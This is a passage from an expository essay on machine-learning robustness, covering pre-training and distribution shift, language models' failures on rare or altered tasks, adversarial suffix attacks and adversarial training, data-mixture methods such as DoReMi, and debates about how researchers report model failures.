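The fine-tuned model correctly gives a restaurant review that only complains about the food a score of −2, while the model trained from zero gives it 0, which is neither positive nor negative. If the review also calls the service unpredictable, the fine-tuned model gives it 2.94 − 2 = 0.94 and labels it positive. Before fine-tuning, the same model would have given it −2, because after pre-training the word "unpredictable" had no effect on the score. Fine-tuning on film reviews made the word count as positive.

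The argument is for a single-layer classifier trained until the loss stops falling. In the earlier example of feature distortion, training on film reviews also affected the score for food because the final layer was shared. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the rule holds for real networks.

They first compared 55 pre-trained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pre-trained models had a lot of effective robustness on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, a close reconstruction of the original test set, none had more than 1.8 points of it, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned pictures.

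Next they altered ImageNet so that they knew the cause of each failure. In one in-support shift, a colour tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test, and in the other, some classes became more or less common. In the two out-of-support shifts, tints or upside-down pictures appeared only in the test. Pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness to the new tints and the upside-down pictures, but almost none to the misleading tint or the changed class frequencies. Training the final layer first, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, didn't help with the in-support shifts either. Both methods limit feature distortion, but the model still fits the biased data.

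Natural shifts usually mix the two types. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, then used it to find test pictures that looked like ImageNet pictures. On both the sketches and the ImageNet-R artworks, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet. The gap remained after the researchers reweighted the pictures to make the two groups equally difficult. But only 162 of about 50,900 sketches looked like ImageNet pictures, so the estimate for that group is rough.

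### Sixty-four unbiased examples

If pre-training makes a model robust to unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, and a small dataset is much easier to clean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on CelebA, the hair-colour dataset in which models can use gender as a shortcut because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men.

Researchers took 32 photographs of women and made an edited copy of each, changing only the hair colour, from blond to another colour or the reverse. Each woman therefore appeared once with each label, so age, hairstyle and other features could not predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high accuracy and was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which had little effective robustness. It also did better on pictures of men than models trained from scratch on the edited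 pictures, which needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy.

Unlike group DRO, this approach doesn't require anyone to label the shortcut. It only requires knowing which feature *should* determine the answer and being able to change that feature without changing others. This is easy for hair colour but would be harder for a film review, where turning praise into criticism can change most of the words.

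Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined pre-training with a method that retrains only the final layer on data balanced between groups. On the WILDS satellite images, which test a model on later years and under-represented regions, pre-training and the balanced retraining corrected largely different mistakes. Together they corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone. This suggests that some of the robustness algorithms are still useful for pre-trained models. But all the experiments were on images, and most used full fine-tuning. A prompted model never fits the biased task data, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

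### Learning from the exceptions to a shortcut

Pre-trained models beat models trained from scratch on HANS, the inference test on which word-overlap shortcuts fail. This seems to contradict the rule, because the shortcuts come from the fine-tuning data and pre-training should not help. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated the reason in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. For paraphrase detection, they trained models on pairs of questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

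| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base design, no pre-training | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, both larger models and more pre-training text helped. On PAWS, neither made much difference.

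Tu and colleagues suspected that the models were learning from exceptions in the training data. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 examples, they counted 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. (McCoy's earlier count of 261 apparently used a narrower criterion.) They then removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap, in growing numbers, and retrained the models. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than 727, those with only partial overlap probably helped as well.

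So BERT had not learned from its pre-training text that word overlap is a poor guide to inference, or at least did not use that knowledge after fine-tuning. Pre-training helped it learn from a few hundred exceptions that a model trained from scratch could not use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with their rule, because when exceptions are very rare, an exceptional input is almost new to the model, and pre-training helps it extrapolate from the few it has seen. In their own experiment with misleading tints, pre-trained models gained some effective robustness when exceptions were rare, but almost none at the other exception rates tested.

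Models need more exceptions in their training data when those exceptions are complicated. The Quora data contain 247 non-paraphrase pairs with the same words, which was evidently too few. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples from each test, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9 words, whereas PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar.

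Longer fine-tuning also helped on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Andreassen and colleagues found the opposite for image models, whose effective robustness declined during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that BERT needed time to learn the exceptions to the overlap shortcut from the task data, while the image models already had knowledge of unusual pictures from pre-training, which further fine-tuning could only erode. In either case, the point where in-domain accuracy levels off may be the wrong place to stop training.

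### Tasks that are rare in the pre-training text

A prompted model still depends on what it learned in pre-training. Thomas McCoy, who had led the HANS study, and new colleagues predicted some failures from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. A model trained this way should do better when the task is common in that text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and probability ought to be irrelevant.

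McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that are about equally complex, where one is more common than the other. One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

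| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From their first letters: 76% | From their second letters: 3% |
| Translate a sentence into a play language | Pig Latin, adding "-ay": 39% | An invented version, adding "-uv": 13% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit, 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
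| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

A method for shift ciphers that handles shifts of 1 and 3 should also handle a shift of 2. GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift except the three common ones (1, 3 and 13), so it had evidently learned those separately. Difficulty is a poor explanation, since GPT-4 managed a shift of 13 but not most of the smaller ones. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

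GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its mistakes were often fluent. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A preference for likely sentences makes a model more accurate on ordinary text, because most of what people write is likely, but biases it towards wrong answers when the correct one is unusual.

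These are failures of 2023 models that answered without extended reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. o1 scored 100% when forming words from first letters, the common task, and 99.9% when forming them from second letters, the rare one.

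Scores that close to 100% can hide a remaining difference, so they made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word in the list to be sorted began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. o1 again did better on alphabetical than on reverse order. In the other, the coded messages were less likely sentences, and o1 decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens to reason about second letters than about first letters, although its accuracy was almost equal.

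The results for o1 are evidence against a fixed limit on accuracy in rare tasks. By reasoning, o1 worked out many answers that GPT-4 had failed to produce directly, but it cost more to run and showed the same pattern of errors when the work got difficult. If rare tasks take more reasoning, a model's accuracy on them depends partly on how much reasoning its user pays for.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

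*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2023) approached the same question by changing the rules of familiar tasks. In base 9, for instance, where the number after 8 is written 10, addition works as it does in base 10 except that a person carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, then writes 3 and carries 1. The total is 63 instead of 62.

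A model might fail because it didn't understand the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues included a simpler check for each task. For addition, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, GPT-4 answered 90% of these check questions correctly but did much worse at addition. The figures below are for two-digit sums, with GPT-4 working step by step.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
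|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| With 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven tasks with altered rules. The models consistently did worse than under the usual rules, though usually still better than guessing. GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% in an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, the drop was smaller, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

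Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some general reasoning with procedures specific to the usual rules. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones, which would be odd if the models had only memorised answers. The researchers acknowledged that the versions might differ in difficulty, since base 11 has an extra digit, and that people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. But people could probably get the sums right with enough time.

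The worked examples suggest that much of the failure came from trouble applying the rule rather than from a missing ability. Sixteen examples in the prompt reduced the gap between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 points to about 12 without changing the weights. Wu and colleagues emphasised that the improvement was levelling off and the gap had not closed. The low score without examples still matters to users, who may not think to add sixteen examples when they give a model an unusual rule. These figures are for early 2023 models, and the o1 results show how quickly such numbers can go out of date.

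### Reasoning outside the training distribution

*Chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model works step by step, helps with unfamiliar problems only if the steps still work on them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argued that models mostly reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data. Nobody knows everything a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained their own models from scratch on strings of letters.

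The problems use two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter of the string to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write out the intermediate string as well as the answer.

| What the model trained on, and what it had to do | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| The same pair of operations in training and test | 100% |
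| Both operations and three of the four possible pairs, then the fourth pair | 0.01% |
| One operation, then a pair combining it with an unseen one | 0% |
| One operation, then only the unseen one | 0% |

The model in the second row of the table was trained on every operation, but never on the missing one applied twice in a row. It got every intermediate string right but nearly every answer wrong, because it followed a correct first step with the second step of a pair from its training. Moving letters along the alphabet and moving them within the string have the same result in either order, so other models, trained on one order and tested on the other, could write the wrong intermediate string and still reach the correct answer. In that test, the written reasoning was 0% correct and the final answers were 100% correct.

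Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If no loss can exceed $B$ and the training and test distributions differ by $\Delta$ (their total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then with high probability

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

A small difference between distributions therefore guarantees a small increase in error. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least $B$, which the error can never exceed, so the bound adds no information. The theorem does not show that a large difference causes failure, so the case for a "mirage" depends on the experiments.

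It is hard to generalize from these experiments to large language models. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report a similar dependence on training data in models of up to 14 billion, which are still small. The narrow training data is a bigger problem than the models' size. Training on three pairs of operations does little to make a network learn a general procedure for combining them. The training data may have fallen below a threshold of task diversity like the one Raventós and colleagues found for regression. Scoring by exact match also makes the failure look more complete than it was, since an answer with one wrong letter scores the same as gibberish. On the missing pair, the outputs differed from the correct ones by an average edit distance of only 0.13, where 0 means identical.

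A model that cannot invent a missing pattern may still need very few examples to learn it. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a little data of the unseen kind, about 0.015% was generally enough for the models to pick it up quickly. This resembles Tu's result, where a few hundred exceptions among 393,000 examples made the difference.

### What the rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows

If large models could only repeat familiar patterns, they should do badly on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds such tests, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at the release, 0.50%. This result fits Zhao's view very well.

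The low March score proved not to be a lasting limit on language models, as scores rose sharply within six months. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about *how* the models improved. They may have become better at exploring and learning from situations unlike any in their training. But once a benchmark is public, developers can also train models on similar tasks, even if the test environments are kept private to prevent memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues had seen a gain of this sort when training on reworded problems from half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half. Public scores alone can't show how much of the rise came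 from such training.

Some of the difficulty may have come from the software around the model rather than from generalisation. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The weights were the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. A low score can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had already tried, not that it was unable to work out an unfamiliar environment. The foundation did not claim that Astra had reached general intelligence.

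The first score on a new benchmark better measures how a model copes with unfamiliar tasks, because later scores also depend on how quickly developers can familiarize the model with them. Both abilities matter in practice. A hospital with an unusual way of writing notes would prefer a model that can handle them on the first day, but one that needs a few examples could also work well. To separate the two abilities, a researcher could test Astra on a new type of environment before its developers had seen anything like it, and compare the result with the 0.50% score from March.

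### Inputs designed to cause mistakes

Adversarial examples differ from the other failures because an attacker is looking for them. A classifier that is right about 99% of restaurant reviews may be accurate enough for a restaurant website, but an attacker needs only one input from the remaining 1% and can search for it automatically.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether larger models resist such searches better. It fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data, for tasks including spam detection and judging film reviews. The attacks added a short string, chosen either at random or by a more effective automatic search, to the end of a text. A spam message with a few meaningless characters at the end is still spam, so the correct label did not change.

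Without any defence, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling of model size and sometimes a tenfold increase. On film reviews, robustness fell at two of the steps up in model size. On spam, it barely changed between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Versions of the same model saved at slightly different points near the end of pre-training also varied a lot in robustness. Howe and colleagues suggested that training can reach many solutions that are equally accurate on ordinary text, that only some of these resist attack, and that model size has little influence on which one it reaches.

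Size mattered more once the researchers used adversarial training. They started with 2,000 ordinary examples and, in each round, attacked the model, added 200 of the attacked texts with their correct labels and trained it again. Larger models needed fewer attacked texts to improve and became more robust. After ten rounds on film reviews, a stronger version of the same search succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Larger models that had trained only on random strings also became more resistant to the automatic search, while smaller ones did not. The larger models may have learned something general, such as ignoring a suspicious ending.

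Jia and Liang's retrained model failed in 2017 when they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start, so this transfer to a different attack is progress, though limited. Every string came at the end of the text, and the models in the adversarial training experiments had at most about 1 billion parameters. Each round of training also costs more for a larger model, so a small model might do as well on the same budget. And an attack that works less than 20% of the time is still useful to someone who can try repeatedly.

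Adversarial training can only include attacks that somebody has thought of. In the 2022 CS224U Podcast interview, Liang gave this as a reason for his pessimism about guarantees. He said developers were correcting models reactively, so they would train a model not to do one bad thing and it would do another. He doubted that even a very large number of examples would rule out every exploit in a system that can receive almost any input.

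Chris Potts objected that "guarantees" was a very strong word, since people can be tricked too. He thought it might even be reassuring if the same tricks fooled models and people, because we would at least understand the models' mistakes. Liang replied that machines already exceed people in many ways, so there was no reason to accept a human standard where safety is at stake. He wanted AI systems to meet the standard of ordinary computers, which do arithmetic far more reliably than any person.

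An ordinary program can meet that standard because someone designs each step and can sometimes prove that the steps give the right result. Liang pointed out that foundation models can't be "correct by construction" in this sense, since their abilities emerge from training data. Howe's experiments measure how often particular attacks succeed on particular models, and larger models with better training can lower those rates. A guarantee would require an argument that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

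## How the research agenda changed

Liang was pessimistic about guarantees but did not turn to studying more attacks. He told Imbue that breaking systems was no longer "where the action is", and that he would rather understand the models, find uses for them and study their effect on society.

Liang's new work began when he asked a colleague, Chris Ré, why Stanford shouldn't train its own GPT-3, an idea he described on the CS224U Podcast as almost whimsical. As more people joined the discussion, they decided that copying the model would be impressive but would not make the most of a university. In 2021 Liang founded the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which a year later had more than 200 members, including economists, lawyers and medical researchers. He did not expect it to compete with OpenAI or Google on size. He thought an independent institution was well placed to test and document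 the models that companies were selling, so that buyers would have something like a nutrition label. He also saw that if a label listed ten benchmarks, companies would work on those and neglect unlisted risks.

The centre's benchmark, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), is an attempt at such a label. Each evaluation combines a scenario, such as summarisation or sentiment analysis, with a model, a way of adapting it to the task, and one or more metrics. Robustness, to which McCoy and colleagues had devoted a whole dataset, is one of the general metrics, alongside accuracy. Including it among the properties a buyer can compare makes it harder to overlook, but a measure meant for many scenarios can't easily target one particular shortcut the way HANS did for MultiNLI.

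### What the 2021 report expected of pre-training

The centre introduced itself with a report of about 200 pages, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar and five colleagues wrote its chapter on robustness. The seven included Shiori Sagawa, who had worked on group DRO, Pang Wei Koh, who had led WILDS, and Rohan Taori, who had led the test of 204 image models. Some of them had therefore developed methods that competed with the foundation models they were assessing.

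Xie and colleagues called foundation models "a particularly promising approach to robustness". Their main example was a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Developers could pre-train it on unlabelled images of the whole world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria and use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Xie and colleagues also pointed to CLIP's large advantage on sketches, a kind of test on which adversarial training and IRM had helped little.

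Xie and colleagues did not expect pre-training to remove spurious correlations. Models learn these from biases in both the pre-training data and the task data, and a larger model learns from the same biased data. Pre-training could help a model learn from exceptions to a shortcut, but it could also add biases, such as the demographic biases found in GPT-3. They also expected models to handle changes over time poorly, because the training data doesn't include facts that changed later. They warned against assuming that a model trained on many images can handle all images. Without fine-tuning, CLIP did badly on satellite pictures, and pre-training on ImageNet hardly helped large models with medical scans. The report's chapter on security added that foundation models had gained little robustness to worst-case adversarial changes.

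The forecast about spurious correlations has held up well, as later experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues show. The forecast about extrapolation is harder to judge, because the chapter said only that there "may be limits". The chapter called it a major open problem to work out which shifts pre-training helps with. It also called for adaptation methods designed for distribution shift, and Kumar's LP-FT and the weight averaging of Wortsman and colleagues are attempts at such methods.

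### Ludwig Schmidt and the design of training data

Ludwig Schmidt co-authored the 2020 study of 204 image models, which concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithmic ideas. His later work turned to training data instead. He helped create LAION-5B, an open collection of captioned pictures, and in 2024 he gave a workshop talk called *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*. In early 2026 he taught Stanford's *CS525*, a graduate course on training data in which the students' project was to build a training set.

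Schmidt teaches that better training data caused CLIP's robustness, and that earlier changes to network design or training algorithms brought no meaningful gains on the benchmarks where CLIP succeeded. He calls ImageNet a "model organism", like the fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals, and says that similar results often hold for other datasets and problems.

This verdict fairly summarizes what Taori, Fang and their colleagues found on the ImageNet tests, but it covers only the earlier algorithms. Weight averaging, which also leaves the data unchanged, made fine-tuned CLIP models more robust on the same kind of test. Changing the procedure can evidently help a lot once a model has learned from good data. The ImageNet results also provide little evidence about group DRO, which was not among the methods tested but did help on some text datasets with known groups.

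The results for text mostly agree with Schmidt, although fine-tuned language models never showed an advantage as large as CLIP's on sketches. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) makes the milder claim that the gains from diverse data "often exceed" those from a more sophisticated algorithm. This claim fits the evidence outside ImageNet better.

Schmidt's course also covers DataComp-LM, a benchmark that compares sets of pre-training data in controlled experiments, with models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. This reverses the design of DomainBed, which compared algorithms on the same data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the project's best-known dataset scored 64% on the MMLU exam questions, with 6.6 times less computing power than comparable models had used. When the researchers asked people to judge the quality of texts, the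 judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some automatic filters that disagreed with the judges led to better models, so people are apparently not very good at telling which text a model will learn most from.

### How DoReMi uses group DRO to choose data

A developer who can't rely on judgement could let an algorithm choose the data. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to decide how much of the training text should come from each source, such as Wikipedia, web pages or computer code. Developers had mostly set these proportions by intuition, or by training many models and comparing them on chosen tasks, which is expensive and may produce proportions that suit only those tasks. Xie had written the robustness chapter with Sagawa, and Liang was a co-author of *DoReMi*.

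DoReMi begins by training a small *reference model* in the ordinary way on the default proportions. It then trains a second model of the same size, the *proxy*, with group DRO, treating each source as a group. Here $L_i$ is the average loss per token on source $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the *excess loss*, or how much worse the proxy does on a source than the reference model. During training, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies each source's weight by $e^{\text{excess loss}}$ and rescales the weights, which raises the weight of sources with a high excess loss. The new proportions are the weights averaged over the whole run. The developer then trains a large model on these proportions in the ordinary way, without either small model.

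An invented example with three sources shows why the method subtracts the reference model's loss:

| Source | Reference loss | Proxy loss | Excess loss | Weight before | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial numbers | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Copyright notices | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 42.7% |

Ordinary group DRO would concentrate on the serial numbers, where the loss is highest, even though no model can learn to predict them. The copyright notices are so repetitive that the proxy has almost nothing left to learn from them. The reviews have the most room for improvement, because the reference model shows that a model of this size can do better on them.

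Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters each to set the proportions for one with 8 billion. On The Pile, which has 22 sources, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from ArXiv from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks, mostly factual questions, rose by 6.5 points. The model needed 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that a model with the default proportions reached in 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing power as training the large one.

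The loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the sources in between also helps with the rest. The gain was smaller on a second collection with only 8 sources. After a second round, DoReMi matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

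The oddest result concerns the proxy itself. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained by group DRO was worse than an ordinary one, but the proportions it produced were still useful:

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Average loss over the 22 sources | Sources where it beat the default model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default proportions | 1.87 | |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.02 | 0 |
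| Ordinary training, DoReMi's proportions | 1.83 | 19 |

So group DRO worked here as a way to choose data, but failed as a way to train a robust model. It also seems to choose worse mixtures when the proxy model is larger. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 1.54 with proportions from the 1-billion-parameter proxy, compared with 1.40 with those from the 280-million-parameter proxy and 1.64 with the defaults. The two proxies also gave the most weight to different collections of web text, which suggests that there is no single best mixture for the method to find. Although Xie and colleagues present DoReMi as a response to the shift between pre-training and later tasks, they measured loss and accuracy, not effective robustness.

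### Data mixing after DoReMi

Other groups have had trouble getting consistent gains from methods that learn how much data to take from each source. *Aioli* (2024) compared existing methods and found that none consistently beat taking equal amounts from every source, which requires no extra training runs. DomainBed had similarly found that robustness algorithms did not consistently beat ERM.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) tested DoReMi with a larger budget. The table gives the loss on three of the paper's five tests after the longest training runs.

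| Proportions | Exam questions (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Python problems (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of OLMo, an open model | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| DoReMi, starting from the sources' natural sizes | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| DoReMi, starting from equal shares | 1.77 | 2.42 | 3.74 |

OLMo's proportions also did better on ARC's science questions and nearly tied with the better version of DoReMi on translation. The gap between the two versions of DoReMi is larger than the gap between the two methods' best results, so the choice of starting proportions, which a person still has to make, can matter more than the algorithm.

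*DataFlex* (2026) is more favourable. DoReMi and ODM, a method that adjusts the proportions during training, both beat fixed proportions on MMLU. But the best score was 26.04%, and guessing gives 25%, so the scores are almost no evidence of which model knows more. The losses are more informative. In the smaller experiment, DoReMi had the lowest loss on the two largest sources, and ODM had the lowest on several small ones, including books and scientific papers. DoReMi was built to protect the worst-off group but favoured the largest sources, probably because it prioritises sources with the most room for improvement, regardless of their size or rarity.

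Xie and colleagues had suggested dividing the data more finely than by source, and later methods do so. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) mixes clusters of similar documents, and *SampleMix* (2025) weighs the quality and diversity of each document. It was also unclear whether proportions chosen with a small model suit a large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) lists work on adjusting the mixture for scale and on formulas for predicting a model's loss from its data mixture.

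Some of these methods have dropped the worst-case idea. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and uses the mixture predicted to perform best. *Nemotron-CLIMB* tunes its mixture on sample questions from three benchmarks, then tests the model on those benchmarks and others. DoReMi was designed for a developer who doesn't know what people will use the model for. Tuning for particular uses makes sense when the developer knows them, but it brings back the risk Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid, that the mixture will suit a few benchmarks and little else.

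### Old failures cited as current ones

Some robustness researchers began working on data, while others argued about how to describe the failures they had already found. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers had become so wary of hype that they often described language models as weaker than they were.

Bowman's first example was Jia and Liang's experiment with distracting sentences. Researchers were still citing it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although it tested models that came before BERT. The best of those models scored 81 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 39 with the distracting sentences. BERT scored 87 and 64, and XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69. Bowman was right that the old figures no longer described the best models, but XLNet still dropped 20 points, compared with 42 for the best model in the original experiment.

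He also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pre-trained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Some delay is reasonable, since careful analysis takes time, but a reader who surveys the literature will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Old and new models can perform very differently. On a small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

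Bowman thought this did practical harm. A company that sees a model working well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their correct warnings about bias. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for stronger ones. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Under this rule, researchers could still cite HANS, but they would have to say that the model that failed was BERT, from 2018, and that McCoy and colleagues wrote the sentences to defeat shortcuts they expected it to use.

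### Test sets built to fool one model

The last part of that rule reflects Bowman's objection to *adversarially collected* test sets, which people build by writing examples that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of restaurant reviews, and a researcher collects 1,000 reviews from the remaining 1%. The classifier scores 0% on them. An equally accurate classifier that makes unrelated mistakes would score about 99%. Neither score measures how well the classifier judges reviews.

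People can fail such a test too. Annotators often disagree about language for good reasons, so even a careful reader will sometimes differ from the majority, and would score 0% on a test made up only of those cases. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability, though he accepted that the tests can help researchers find the limits of a model or its training data. He treated comparisons between models as a separate question, but the example with two classifiers suggests that comparisons can also mislead, at least when one of the models was the target.

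Potts defended adversarial testing when the two men discussed it on the CS224U Podcast in 2023. He argued that anyone who releases a model will find the world "incredibly adversarial" towards it, so it is better to look for the embarrassing failures before release. He liked Dynabench, a platform where people interactively try to fool a model, and said it would be even better with ten models instead of one.

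Bowman agreed with nearly all of this, and by the end the dispute was mostly about which number to publish. He objected to publishing the resulting examples as a fixed benchmark for other models. He preferred another of Dynabench's measures, which records how often people succeed in fooling the model. That measure describes the model being attacked and can be repeated for each new one, so it avoids the problem with the two classifiers.

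They differed more on what to tell the public. Potts said he gets emails from people who want to do things like judge job applications with a sentiment model trained only on film reviews. He was tempted to tell them that the model can't do it at all, even if that undersells what a suitable model could do. Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to each other, and that they could show with proper evidence that a plan like this would fail.

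Bowman's work was changing too. He had helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded several third prizes, but no entry met the standard for first prize. Failures that grow with scale are evidently hard to find, although a contest of five or six months can't show that they are rare. He then set up a group at New York University to study *alignment*, which he described as the problem of getting a capable model to do what people want. He wanted to study questions that would still matter once the weaknesses of current models had gone.

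### The case for continuing to study distribution shift

Researchers who still work on distribution shift accept that pre-training helps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the special methods have not brought consistent benefits across benchmarks, which Liang and Schmidt could take as a reason to work on something else. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is still an unsolved problem, and their experiments give them good reason to, because pre-training did so little about biases in the task data. They add that biases from pre-training can survive fine-tuning. Handling new kinds of text is a different problem, so the success of large models there was not a reason to stop studying such biases.

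*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* attributes shortcuts to training data that don't fully specify the task, and asks whether detailed annotations on fewer examples would help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found encouraging evidence that they would by fine-tuning CLIP on 64 edited photographs, though only for hair colour.

Shared models have also created a concern that did not exist in 2017, when a shortcut in a film-review classifier affected one product. The 2021 report pointed out that many systems may now depend on the same foundation model, so one weakness could make all of them fail together. Each remaining failure is therefore more serious, even if there are fewer of them.

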